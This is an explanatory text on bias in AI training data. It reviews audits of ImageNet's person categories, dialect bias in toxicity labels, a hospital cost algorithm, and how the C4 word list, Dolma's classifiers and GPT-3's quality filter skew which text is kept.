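ImageNet took 2,832 categories of people from WordNet. In *Excavating AI* (September 2019), the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen described photographs of strangers filed under categories such as "failure", "snob" and "kleptomaniac", and under racist and misogynistic slurs. They had also trained a model on only the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. The program found the face in an uploaded photograph and assigned it a category. Some people got "woman" or "microeconomist", and many got racist labels, according to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019).

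In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, who included members of ImageNet's original team, reviewed the dataset's person categories. Twelve graduate students first marked categories as unsafe. Crowdworkers then rated each remaining category from 1 to 5 by how easily they could picture it, and the researchers recommended training only on categories that scored at least 4.

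| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Not marked unsafe | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Also easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The 1,593 unsafe categories included neutral terms as well as slurs. The students marked "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", for example, because applying them to a stranger's photograph could cause offence. Their instructions were to mark a category whenever they were in doubt.

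ImageNet's makers had removed the categories that WordNet described as offensive, but they missed many others. Workers couldn't correct this by voting, because they judged only whether a picture matched its category. Search engines made agreement easier by returning the most distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian", for example, may return people in traditional costume, and workers can easily agree on those pictures even though nobody can reliably recognise a Bahamian from a photograph.

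A model's accuracy was also a poor guide to whether pictures had been labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the categories they considered safe. It was right 89% of the time on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, largely because many of the pictures showed ancient objects. It was right only 20.5% of the time on "conversational partner", even though the voters had correctly approved pictures of people talking.

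Even the categories kept after the review were unbalanced. Crowdworkers described the people in 100 random images from each of 139 of these categories. On average, only 6.2% of the images showed someone with dark skin, but the figure was 66.4% for "rapper".

The effect on other models was probably limited, because ImageNet-1k, the subset that most researchers used, has only three person categories: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

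### Toxicity labels and African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. A program estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE), also called African American Language. The higher this estimate, the more likely annotators were to have labelled the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the first collection) or abusive (0.35 in the second).

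The researchers trained a classifier on each collection and measured its false positive rates against the annotators' labels:

| Training collection | False label | AAE | English associated with white Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first of these gaps was not visible in overall accuracy. The classifier trained on the smaller collection was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of the others. Its total error rate on AAE tweets was 5.7% and its false positive rate was 46.3%, so at most about 12% of those tweets can have had a label other than "offensive". The classifier could therefore score well by calling nearly all AAE tweets offensive.

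The annotators may not have been the only cause. The smaller collection began with a Twitter search for terms from a list of hate speech, and some words that are insults from outsiders are ordinary or friendly within a community. The search may therefore have collected an unusual sample of AAE. Sap and colleagues tested whether the bias continued outside these collections by running the first classifier on millions of other tweets. It gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in English associated with white Americans. The gap was smaller among users who had reported their own race, at 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. The comparison assumes that tweets in different dialects are equally offensive on average.

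An experiment tested the effect of the labelling task itself. Separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the estimated dialect and instructions to treat it as a sign of the writer's race, and a third had instructions to consider the writer's likely race. For the AAE tweets, they answered as follows:

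| Share answering "yes" | Text only | Told dialect | Told likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Telling workers the dialect removed about a fifth of the "yes" answers to the first question. It had no statistically significant effect on whether workers were offended themselves. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues had no set of correct answers, so the experiment shows that context changes labels but cannot show which labels are right. The method also depends on an error-prone program to recognise dialect.

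*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found the same pattern in models trained on five sets of tweets. The pattern persists in older models that people still use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a popular toxicity classifier on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English, and found average scores of 0.28 and 0.15, respectively. At every cut-off between the extremes, the classifier flagged more AAE tweets. This test also relied on a program to identify the dialect, and it treated every tweet as harmless. Developers also use toxicity classifiers to filter harmful text from training data, so such errors can affect which text is kept.

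### Health costs as a measure of need

In the fourth audit, the records were accurate but measured the wrong thing. US hospitals use commercial algorithms to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one that affected millions of people. The researchers had its scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

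The algorithm did not use race as an input. It learned from insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. A score *R* is equally well calibrated for two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome *Y*:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

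The reason is that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care and to worse relations between Black patients and the health system. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. When the researchers simulated a selection that removed this gap, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

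The researchers also trained new models on the same hospital's data and changed only the label. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. When it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up, they made up 26.7%. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first.

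Human review did little to correct the scores. Doctors saw information about patients above a lower cut-off and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within the same score bands would have produced 26.9%.

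### Datasheets and archives

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that training datasets come with datasheets, like those that list the operating limits and test results of electronic components. A dataset's makers would record why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what uses they recommend. They would also state whether the data identifies groups such as age or gender, who did the work and what they were paid, whether the people in the data consented, and whether the unprocessed data still exists.

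A datasheet can expose a gap that its writers know about or discover while answering its questions. But makers who never recorded skin type can truthfully write that the dataset does not identify such groups. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or that its labels measure the right thing. For the hospital algorithm, an honest datasheet would have named medical spending as the label. A careful reader might then have questioned that choice, but would have needed the medical records to find the $1,801 difference. Similarly, a description of the crowdworkers who labelled the tweets could make a reader suspect that dialect affected the labels, but confirming this would require comparing labels between dialects.

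Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, wanted developers to intervene earlier, when choosing what data to collect. They contrasted gathering whatever is easy to find online with the work of archivists, who write a mission statement and a collection policy before deciding what to keep. Archives employ trained staff to apply the policy and follow professional codes of ethics. Some also let the communities they document decide what to collect and how to describe it.

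A collection policy helps reviewers detect missing groups by giving them something to compare the dataset with. If the stated aim had been to cover women and men of all skin types, 22 darker-skinned women among 500 people would have been a visible failure. Community members might also have objected to ImageNet's categories or explained the tweets. A collection policy also makes it easier to hold the right people responsible. Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and clients, rather than annotators, often decide which values the labels should reflect.

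This approach has weaknesses. Archives have excluded people throughout their history, and a policy reflects the judgement of whoever writes it. A well-planned collection would not necessarily have revealed that medical spending was a poor measure of illness. Paying trained curators to select individual items is practical only for collections much smaller than a modern web crawl.

### Removing and rebalancing categories

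Yang and colleagues planned to delete the unsafe categories from ImageNet. Deletion works only for categories that someone has recognised as offensive, and opinions about what is offensive change, so the researchers also planned to let users report further categories.

To reduce the imbalance within categories, they proposed a website that would remove pictures of overrepresented groups on request. For privacy, it would also hold back a tenth of the smallest group. Suppose a category has 1,000 pictures, each showing one person, and 62 show someone with dark skin. The website would use about 56 of those and the same number each for light and medium skin, leaving about 168 pictures. This method corrects the proportions only by discarding pictures, so it can't add people who were missing. Balancing skin colour and gender together would usually leave too few pictures.

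The researchers decided not to publish the labels for individuals, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress that person. As a result, outsiders could not use the labels to compare a model's error rates between groups.

In a statement to The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals as a first step but doubted that technical corrections would resolve the deeper issues. They had argued in their essay that no collection of labelled people is neutral. One of their examples was Diversity in Faces, which IBM created after critics showed that the company's software often failed on darker-skinned faces. IBM aimed for an even spread of skin tones, ages, genders and face shapes. The collection was more balanced, but IBM had taken its almost one million photographs from Flickr without the knowledge or consent of the people in them. Crowdworkers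 then guessed these people's ages and genders.

Crawford and Paglen point out that withdrawing a dataset doesn't affect models already trained on it, and makes it harder for researchers to trace those models' biases. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb, a set of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, after other developers had already downloaded it.

### The 2020 argument over data and models

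In June 2020, people ran a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama through PULSE, a Duke University program that turns blurred faces into sharp ones. It produced the face of a white man. PULSE relied on a model trained on Flickr photographs, mostly of white people. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased. He argued that the same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

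Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to dataset bias and that many scholars had already explained why. LeCun answered that he had meant only this case, and he listed other possible sources of bias, including a model's architecture, its objective and how people use it.

LeCun's explanation of the Obama picture was plausible, and PULSE's developers also thought the bias probably came from the training photographs, though they did not rule out other causes. But Gebru's objection concerned harm more broadly, and better data would not settle whether anyone should build a system or how the police might use it. As Yang and colleagues observe, people can use an accurate model with malicious intent.

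The audits provide evidence for both views. Ghimire found that no choice of cut-off removed the gap between dialects, which supports an explanation based on training data. In the hospital algorithm, the records were accurate, but the error was in the choice of what to predict. Whether that is a data problem depends on whether choosing the label counts as curation or model design.

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, accepted that data matters but argued for examining models too, because design choices can increase or reduce harm even when the dataset stays the same. Models tend to learn common patterns early and rare ones late, so stopping training sooner can disadvantage small groups. Techniques that make models smaller or protect privacy can also cause more errors on rare examples while barely changing overall accuracy.

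If a dialect makes up 2% of posts, and a model is wrong on 10% of those and 5% of the rest, its overall error rate is 5.1%. If a smaller version of the model is wrong on 20% of the dialect posts and still 5% of the rest, the overall rate is 5.3%. Errors on the dialect have doubled although nobody changed the data, and a developer who looks only at the overall rate might not notice.

Hooker also pointed out that developers often can't collect complete information about protected groups, so they can't rely on fixing the data alone. Yang and colleagues agreed that models can amplify bias by concentrating on common cases, but argued that changes to the dataset are still necessary because most methods for correcting a model require someone to label the groups first. These positions are compatible, because an imbalance in the data creates the risk and the design of the model affects how much harm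 follows.

### Documentation and consented images since 2021

Later documentation templates are more detailed. *Data Cards* (2022) has separate fields for collected data that the makers included and collected data that they excluded. If the makers fill in the second field properly, readers can learn about removals that they couldn't detect by sampling the finished dataset. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) adds questions about security to the original datasheet.

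*Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes an attempt to extract this kind of information automatically from existing dataset descriptions. That could save work for people choosing between datasets, but it can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. Gebru and colleagues had also advised against automation because answering the questions is supposed to make developers reconsider their choices.

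The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published in *Nature* in 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and regions. The participants were paid, agreed to this use of their pictures and can withdraw them later. They also reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so the benchmark does not depend on other people's guesses about these traits.

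FHIBE includes details such as hairstyle and lighting, which can help explain differences between groups. For example, some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers linked this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. FHIBE has an average of about 24 people per country or region, which is too few for precise comparisons between individual countries.

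The collection is also meant for testing models, so it can show that a model fails on a group but doesn't supply the data needed to train a better one. Consent remains unusual in the larger collections used for training. Ziems and colleagues report that many people whose writing is in web training collections never agreed to its use or even knew about it.

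## Filters that remove harmful text, from 2019

A harm filter trained on labels biased against African American English (AAE) can delete harmless text in that dialect. A list of banned words can have a similar effect, even though it uses no labels.

### The word list behind C4

Google researchers built C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a collection of English web text, from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive to train the language model T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how they removed any page that contained a word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words". This rule ignores context, so it removes a page of advice on safe sex because "sex" is on the list, but misses a cruel insult made of ordinary words.

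The researchers said they removed offensive language, along with source code and placeholder text, because it was unlikely to help with the tasks they wanted T5 to perform. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) note in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the compilers of the filter's word list wanted to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. A false match there means the user has to type a few more characters, whereas in C4 it removes a whole page.

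The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6%. Those documents held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), or 21%. The average removed document therefore had about 1,400 tokens and the average kept document about 430. A rule that needs only one match will tend to have this effect. If each word on a page has the same small chance *p* of being on the list, a page of *n* words is removed with probability:

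1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of removal and a 1,400-word page has a 13% chance, regardless of topic.

The list also affected T5's vocabulary. The researchers derived the model's word pieces from the filtered text, so T5 splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

### The toxicity classifier behind Dolma

A toxicity classifier scores a whole passage. *Dolma* (2024) describes two that the Allen Institute for AI used on a three-trillion-token collection of English text. The developers trained both on forum comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had published with the tags "toxic", "severe toxic", "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". For the "hate" classifier, they counted a comment as harmful if it had any tag other than "obscene". For the "NSFW" classifier, they counted only the comments tagged "obscene", so it is better at finding abusive comments on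 sexual topics than sexual content in general.

Both classifiers use fastText, a fast method that in simplified form learns a weight for each word and averages the weights in a sentence:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + average word weight

Suppose that *b* is −9, neutral words have a weight of 0 and a strong insult has a weight of 60. Suppose also that annotators often marked comments containing a friendly dialect word as toxic, which gave that word a weight of 30. The table applies the two thresholds that Dolma's developers compared:

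| Sentence | Score | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neutral words | 0.0001 | Kept | Kept |
| Insult among 20 words | 0.002 | Kept | Removed |
| Insult among 5 words | 0.95 | Removed | Removed |
| Friendly dialect word among 5 words | 0.05 | Kept | Removed |

Unlike the C4 list, the classifier can keep a sentence that contains a suspicious word if the rest is harmless, and it removes single sentences rather than whole pages. The threshold and the labels both affect how much it harms a dialect.

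In Dolma's tests, a threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the web text, and one of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Small test models generally did better on standard tasks with the stricter threshold of 0.0004. The developers still chose 0.4 because their filters removed mostly different text, and the stricter threshold would have left them with too little.

They did check for dialect bias, which few developers report doing, by running the classifier on Reddit comments from forums devoted to particular places, as a rough sample of different countries' English. The share marked toxic differed by less than 5 percentage points between any two places at every threshold, and they concluded that there was little or no bias. The test assumes that people in a country's forum live there, write in its variety of English and are equally toxic everywhere. Because it compares averages for whole places,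 it could also miss a bias against AAE within the United States. And a gap of less than 5 points isn't always small. If the classifier marked 4% of one country's comments and 8% of another's, the second country would lose twice the share of its comments.

Other developers have reused Jigsaw's labels. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a larger classifier trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples. Its developers wanted to reproduce the scores of Perspective, Jigsaw's own toxicity classifier, so they tested how closely the two classifiers' scores correlated on 50,000 web documents. A high correlation would show that the new classifier scored documents much as Perspective did, but it could not reveal a bias that both had learned from similar labels.

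### What the C4 list removed

Dodge and colleagues recreated C4 with and without the list, which let them examine its effects. They first grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Of the rest, some contained hate speech and some were about medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. A document's topic does not establish whether it is harmful, so the remaining 69% is not an estimate of how much harmless text the list removed.

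The researchers then searched for 22 patterns that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. They measured the link between each term and removal by pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ [P(removed | term) / P(removed)]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 0 if the list removes documents with the term at the average rate. If the list removes 7.6% of all documents but 30.4% of those with the term, the ratio of the two rates is 4 and the PMI, its base-2 logarithm, is 2. Words for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") had the highest PMI.

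The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents to find out how much of this text was harmless. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Because the sample was so small, the margins of error are at least 11 percentage points. By these figures, most of the removed documents with these words were offensive or sexual, the kind of text the list's users meant to remove.

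For dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a program trained on tweets and US census data to assign each document to its most likely variety of English:

| Most likely variety | Removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Native speakers of AAE later rejected most of what this same program identified as AAE, so the 42% partly describes pages that only resemble AAE tweets. Deas and colleagues also used the program, and their counts imply a similar removal rate of 37%. They found that part of the explanation is hip-hop lyrics, which often contain listed words. Nearly 15% of the supposed AAE documents shared phrases with such lyrics before the list was applied, compared with 12% afterwards.

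Filtering also reduced the frequency of every AAE feature that a different program, which looks for grammar instead of vocabulary, can detect. The largest change that Deas and colleagues describe was in sentences without "is" or "are", such as "he running", which were the most common feature before filtering and much rarer after it. The list therefore changed which kind of AAE was left as well as how much. Speakers use these features to different degrees depending on region and class, so the loss may affect some speakers more than others.

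### Why some filters remove more women and others more men

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared several filters on the same web pages. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Early reports often came with code or data, while later ones tended to give a general sentence about removing unsafe content. The survey lists ten model families, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4, whose reports mention no filter for unsafe content. GPT-4 appears to be listed by mistake, because *Dolma*'s review of other developers' practices notes that OpenAI reported using word lists and classifiers to remove erotic content.

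For the experiment, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from a 2024 web crawl. A program found the names of people and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, to determine their gender and origin. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each of the seven filters removed:

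| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
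| Quality filter, web text | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The harm filters generally removed a larger share of mentions of women, and the quality filters a larger share of mentions of men. None of them looks for a person's gender. The difference arises because men and women appear on different kinds of page, and each filter targets particular kinds:

group's removal rate = sum over page types of (share of group's mentions on that type × removal rate for that type)

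The C4 list mostly matched sexual words, such as "sex", "porn" and "nude". Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not in the top five for Western women in the full sample. For men, the most common occupations were nearly the same in the removed text as in the full sample. Suppose 3% of mentions of women and 1% of mentions of men are on sexual pages, and a filter removes 90% of mentions on those pages and 1% of all others. It would remove 3.7% of mentions of women and 1.9% of mentions of men, close to the pattern in the table.

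The quality filters instead kept documents that resembled Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Suppose 60% of mentions of men and 45% of mentions of women are on pages unlike the reference text. A filter that removes 70% of those mentions and 5% of the rest would remove 44% of mentions of men and 34% of mentions of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not analyse occupations for the quality filters, so it is unclear what these pages contained.

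The filters change the balance of the dataset less than readers might expect from the rates in the table. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. At those rates, their share would fall to 21.2% after the C4 list and rise to 24.7% after the web-text quality filter. But the quality filter would remove about eight times as many mentions of Western women as the C4 list. A developer who wants women to be a larger share of the data would therefore rank these filters differently from one who wants more text about women.

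The harm filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check, another toxicity classifier, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Hatebase focuses on racist and misogynist language, but its most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", which can easily appear in a history book or biography.

The study covers only named people with an entry in Wikidata, which has more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners. It doesn't measure what happens to text about communities or about people who are not famous.

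### The June 2026 audit of gender and identity

A later study extended the comparison to words for groups of people, such as "transgender". Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on sentences from about 103,000 web documents. HateBERT, the one not in the earlier experiment, is a language model that its developers retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The filters flagged these shares of the sentences that mentioned each group:

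| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The gaps come almost entirely from the C4 list. Dolma's classifier flagged slightly fewer of the sentences about transgender people than of those about cisgender people.

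These rates are high because the researchers calculated them only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged. They do not mean that the C4 list removes three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. This selection can also make a list appear to treat two groups differently when it doesn't. Suppose a list flags 100 of 10,000 sentences about group A and 100 of 10,000 about group B. If other filters flag another 100 sentences about A but only 30 about B, the list accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about A and 77% of those about B, although it flags 1% of all sentences about each group.

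The published figures also have a problem. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four rates in each column would have to total at least 100%, but the cisgender column totals only 77%. The researchers may have used different thresholds to select the sentences and to calculate the rates. Stranisci and Hardmeier, who counted removals among all mentions, separately support the result for women. Establishing whether there is a gap for transgender people, and how large it is, would require a count among all sentences.

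For the study, two linguistics students also judged whether to remove each of 500 sentences, considering the possible harm of keeping it and of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, but an annotator wanted to keep it because people with the condition could use the information.

The 88.5% comes from a sample for which the researchers chose many sentences that filters and guardrails (models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs) classified differently, so it does not estimate how often filters are wrong on the web. A random sample would have contained a larger share of sentences that every system flags as harmful, and people would probably have removed more of those.

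The students also disagreed with each other. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. If both removed sentences at the same rate, these figures imply that each removed about 17% of the sample and that they agreed on fewer than four in ten of the sentences either wanted to remove. Some of their reasons were value judgments that more careful reading would not settle. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as a commodity, and 22 to keep because removal would make sex workers less visible. Their answers show that some readers would often overrule the filters, but two students are too few to show what most people, or most members of the affected groups, would choose.

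### The harm that filters remove and miss

One argument for harm filters is that the web contains too much harmful text to remove by hand. Dodge and colleagues' clusters contained a great deal of pornography and hate speech, and there were hundreds of millions of documents to check. A word list takes little computation to run, and anyone can read it to see why a page was removed. When Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to judge supposed AAE texts, the version of C4 that had not been filtered with the list had higher rates of inappropriate text and of text that reinforced stereotypes. Removing such text can therefore benefit the groups it demeans, even if the same filter removes some of their own writing.

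The list still missed much unsuitable text. The annotators judged 28.9% of the AAE texts they reviewed from filtered C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce, although they agreed little on which ones (a kappa of 0.188). Many of these texts contained listed words with altered spellings or asterisks. Dodge and colleagues add that people can express contempt through innuendo, without any banned word. They recommend against using word lists to filter web data.

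Quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, the Wikipedia-based quality filter kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of the sentences that harm filters had flagged. The web-text filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Flagged text therefore made up a slightly larger share of the data after quality filtering than before. Flagged text is not necessarily harmful, but the result gives no reason to expect well-written text to be safe.

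Stranisci and colleagues also looked for missed harm by running three guardrails on 257,210 sentences that all four filters had passed. One guardrail, MD-Judge, flagged 2,948 of these, or 1.1%, in the category that covers toxicity and unfair representation. Some flags were clearly reasonable. For example, all three guardrails flagged a sentence advertising sexual webcam performances. But the students would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged text in their sample. At that rate, people would remove only about 260 of the 2,948 sentences. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the students' sample was not random.

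Developers can also detect harmful text without deleting it. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Meta did this for Llama 3 and used the information later in training. Keeping the text lets developers review it and change their minds, but they then have to address the harm later in training.

### Reviewing discarded text by group

A spot check of filtered C4 would reveal almost nothing about the list's effect on African American English (AAE). Based on Deas and colleagues' counts, 4,000 random documents would include about three supposed AAE documents if drawn from the kept text and about 22 if drawn from the discarded text.

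Reviewers would also need to sample each group's discarded text separately, because a high removal rate alone does not show that a filter is unfair. Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed 42% of documents in AAE and 6.2% of those in white-aligned English, but they didn't estimate how much of the removed text in each variety was harmless. The table applies their removal rates to 10,000 documents in each variety and shows how much depends on the missing figure:

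| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Documents discarded | 4,200 | 620 |
| Harmless documents lost, if 60% of discards in both are harmless | 2,520 | 372 |
| Harmless documents lost, if 9% of AAE discards and 60% of the others are harmless | 378 | 372 |

In the middle row, AAE loses almost seven times as many harmless documents. In the last row, the losses of harmless documents are nearly equal, and the higher removal rate mostly reflects a larger amount of harmful text. A reviewer who saw only the kept documents could not distinguish these cases. By checking 400 discarded documents from each variety, reviewers could estimate the share that was harmless in each to within about 5 percentage points. They would still need to sample the kept documents to measure how much harmful text the filter missed.

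Speakers of each variety would be the best reviewers, and they could first confirm that the tweet-based program had identified the variety correctly. Several reviewers should judge each document because people often disagree.

Storage is a minor obstacle to keeping the text that filters remove. Compressed, C4 takes up 305 gigabytes with the word list applied and 380 without it, so the discarded text would take up 75 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Dodge and colleagues published both versions and recommend that developers document what they exclude as well as what they include. The developers of many models publish neither their filters nor their data, so only they can review what was removed.

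## Classifiers that select high-quality text, from 2020

Quality filters keep text that resembles examples people have judged good, so they can discard harmless pages just because the examples included nothing similar.

An early version, *CCNet* (2019), ranked web pages by their similarity to Wikipedia. It trained a small language model for each of 48 languages on that language's Wikipedia and measured each page's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. It then divided each language's pages into three equal parts by perplexity, so that developers could train on the most Wikipedia-like third.

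### GPT-3's filter

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, describes a classifier trained to tell curated text from ordinary web text. The positive examples included Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText (a set of pages that were popular on Reddit). The negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. People chose the collections but didn't label individual documents, so every Common Crawl page in the training sample counted as a negative example, however good it was.

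The classifier gives each page a score from 0 to 1. The developers wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that were unlike the reference texts, so they added an element of chance. For each page, a program draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare. It keeps the page if the number is greater than 1 minus the score. The chance of keeping a page is therefore:

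P(kept) = 1 / (2 − score)ᵅ

OpenAI set α to 9. The makers of *The Pile* (2021), an open collection of training text, used the same rule with α = 3:

| Score | Chance with α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance with α = 3 (The Pile) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

With OpenAI's setting of 9, a page that scores 0.9 is about 16 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.5. The Pile used a setting of 3 to get the amount of text needed. With its classifier, that setting kept 24% of the text, whereas 9 would have kept 6%. Whether a page is kept can therefore depend on how much data a developer wants as well as on the page itself.

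### School newspapers

OpenAI did not publish the filter, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the description. They trained a classifier on 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText, and the same amount from Common Crawl. It correctly classified text as belonging to one group or the other 91.7% of the time.

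They then scored 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers are useful for this purpose because researchers can match each school to census data about its area. Newspapers scored higher on average if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, more educated and more urban places. Each effect was modest, but they add up. The table applies the study's estimates to two imaginary schools:

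| | School A | School B | Effect on B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of county's population | 80% | 5% | +5.2 points |
| Adults with a university degree | 20% | 70% | +3.0 points |
| Median home value | $150,000 | $600,000 | +2.0 points |
| Number of students | 400 | 1,600 | +1.2 points |

The total difference is about 11 points on a scale of 100. If a typical article scores 0.25 at school A and 0.36 at school B, GPT-3's rule has a 0.65% chance of keeping the first and a 1.2% chance of keeping the second, so it is nearly twice as likely to keep school B's article.

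These estimates explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and one doesn't fit a simple preference for wealth, since public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones. The sample also contains only schools that used a particular website template, which probably leaves out the poorest and richest schools.

The subject of an article mattered much more than the school's location. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took away 5. The estimates for schools did not account for subject or length, so part of the link with wealth could exist because students in different places write about different subjects or at different lengths.

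The preference for politics probably comes from the reference texts. In the open copy of WebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and *The Guardian* supplied the most.

### Factual accuracy, essays and literary prizes

Gururangan and colleagues first compared the scores of about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable with those of 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no statistically significant difference. With so many articles, they would almost certainly have detected a large one. A preference for text that resembles professional news would be easier to defend if high scores also went to accurate or well-written work.

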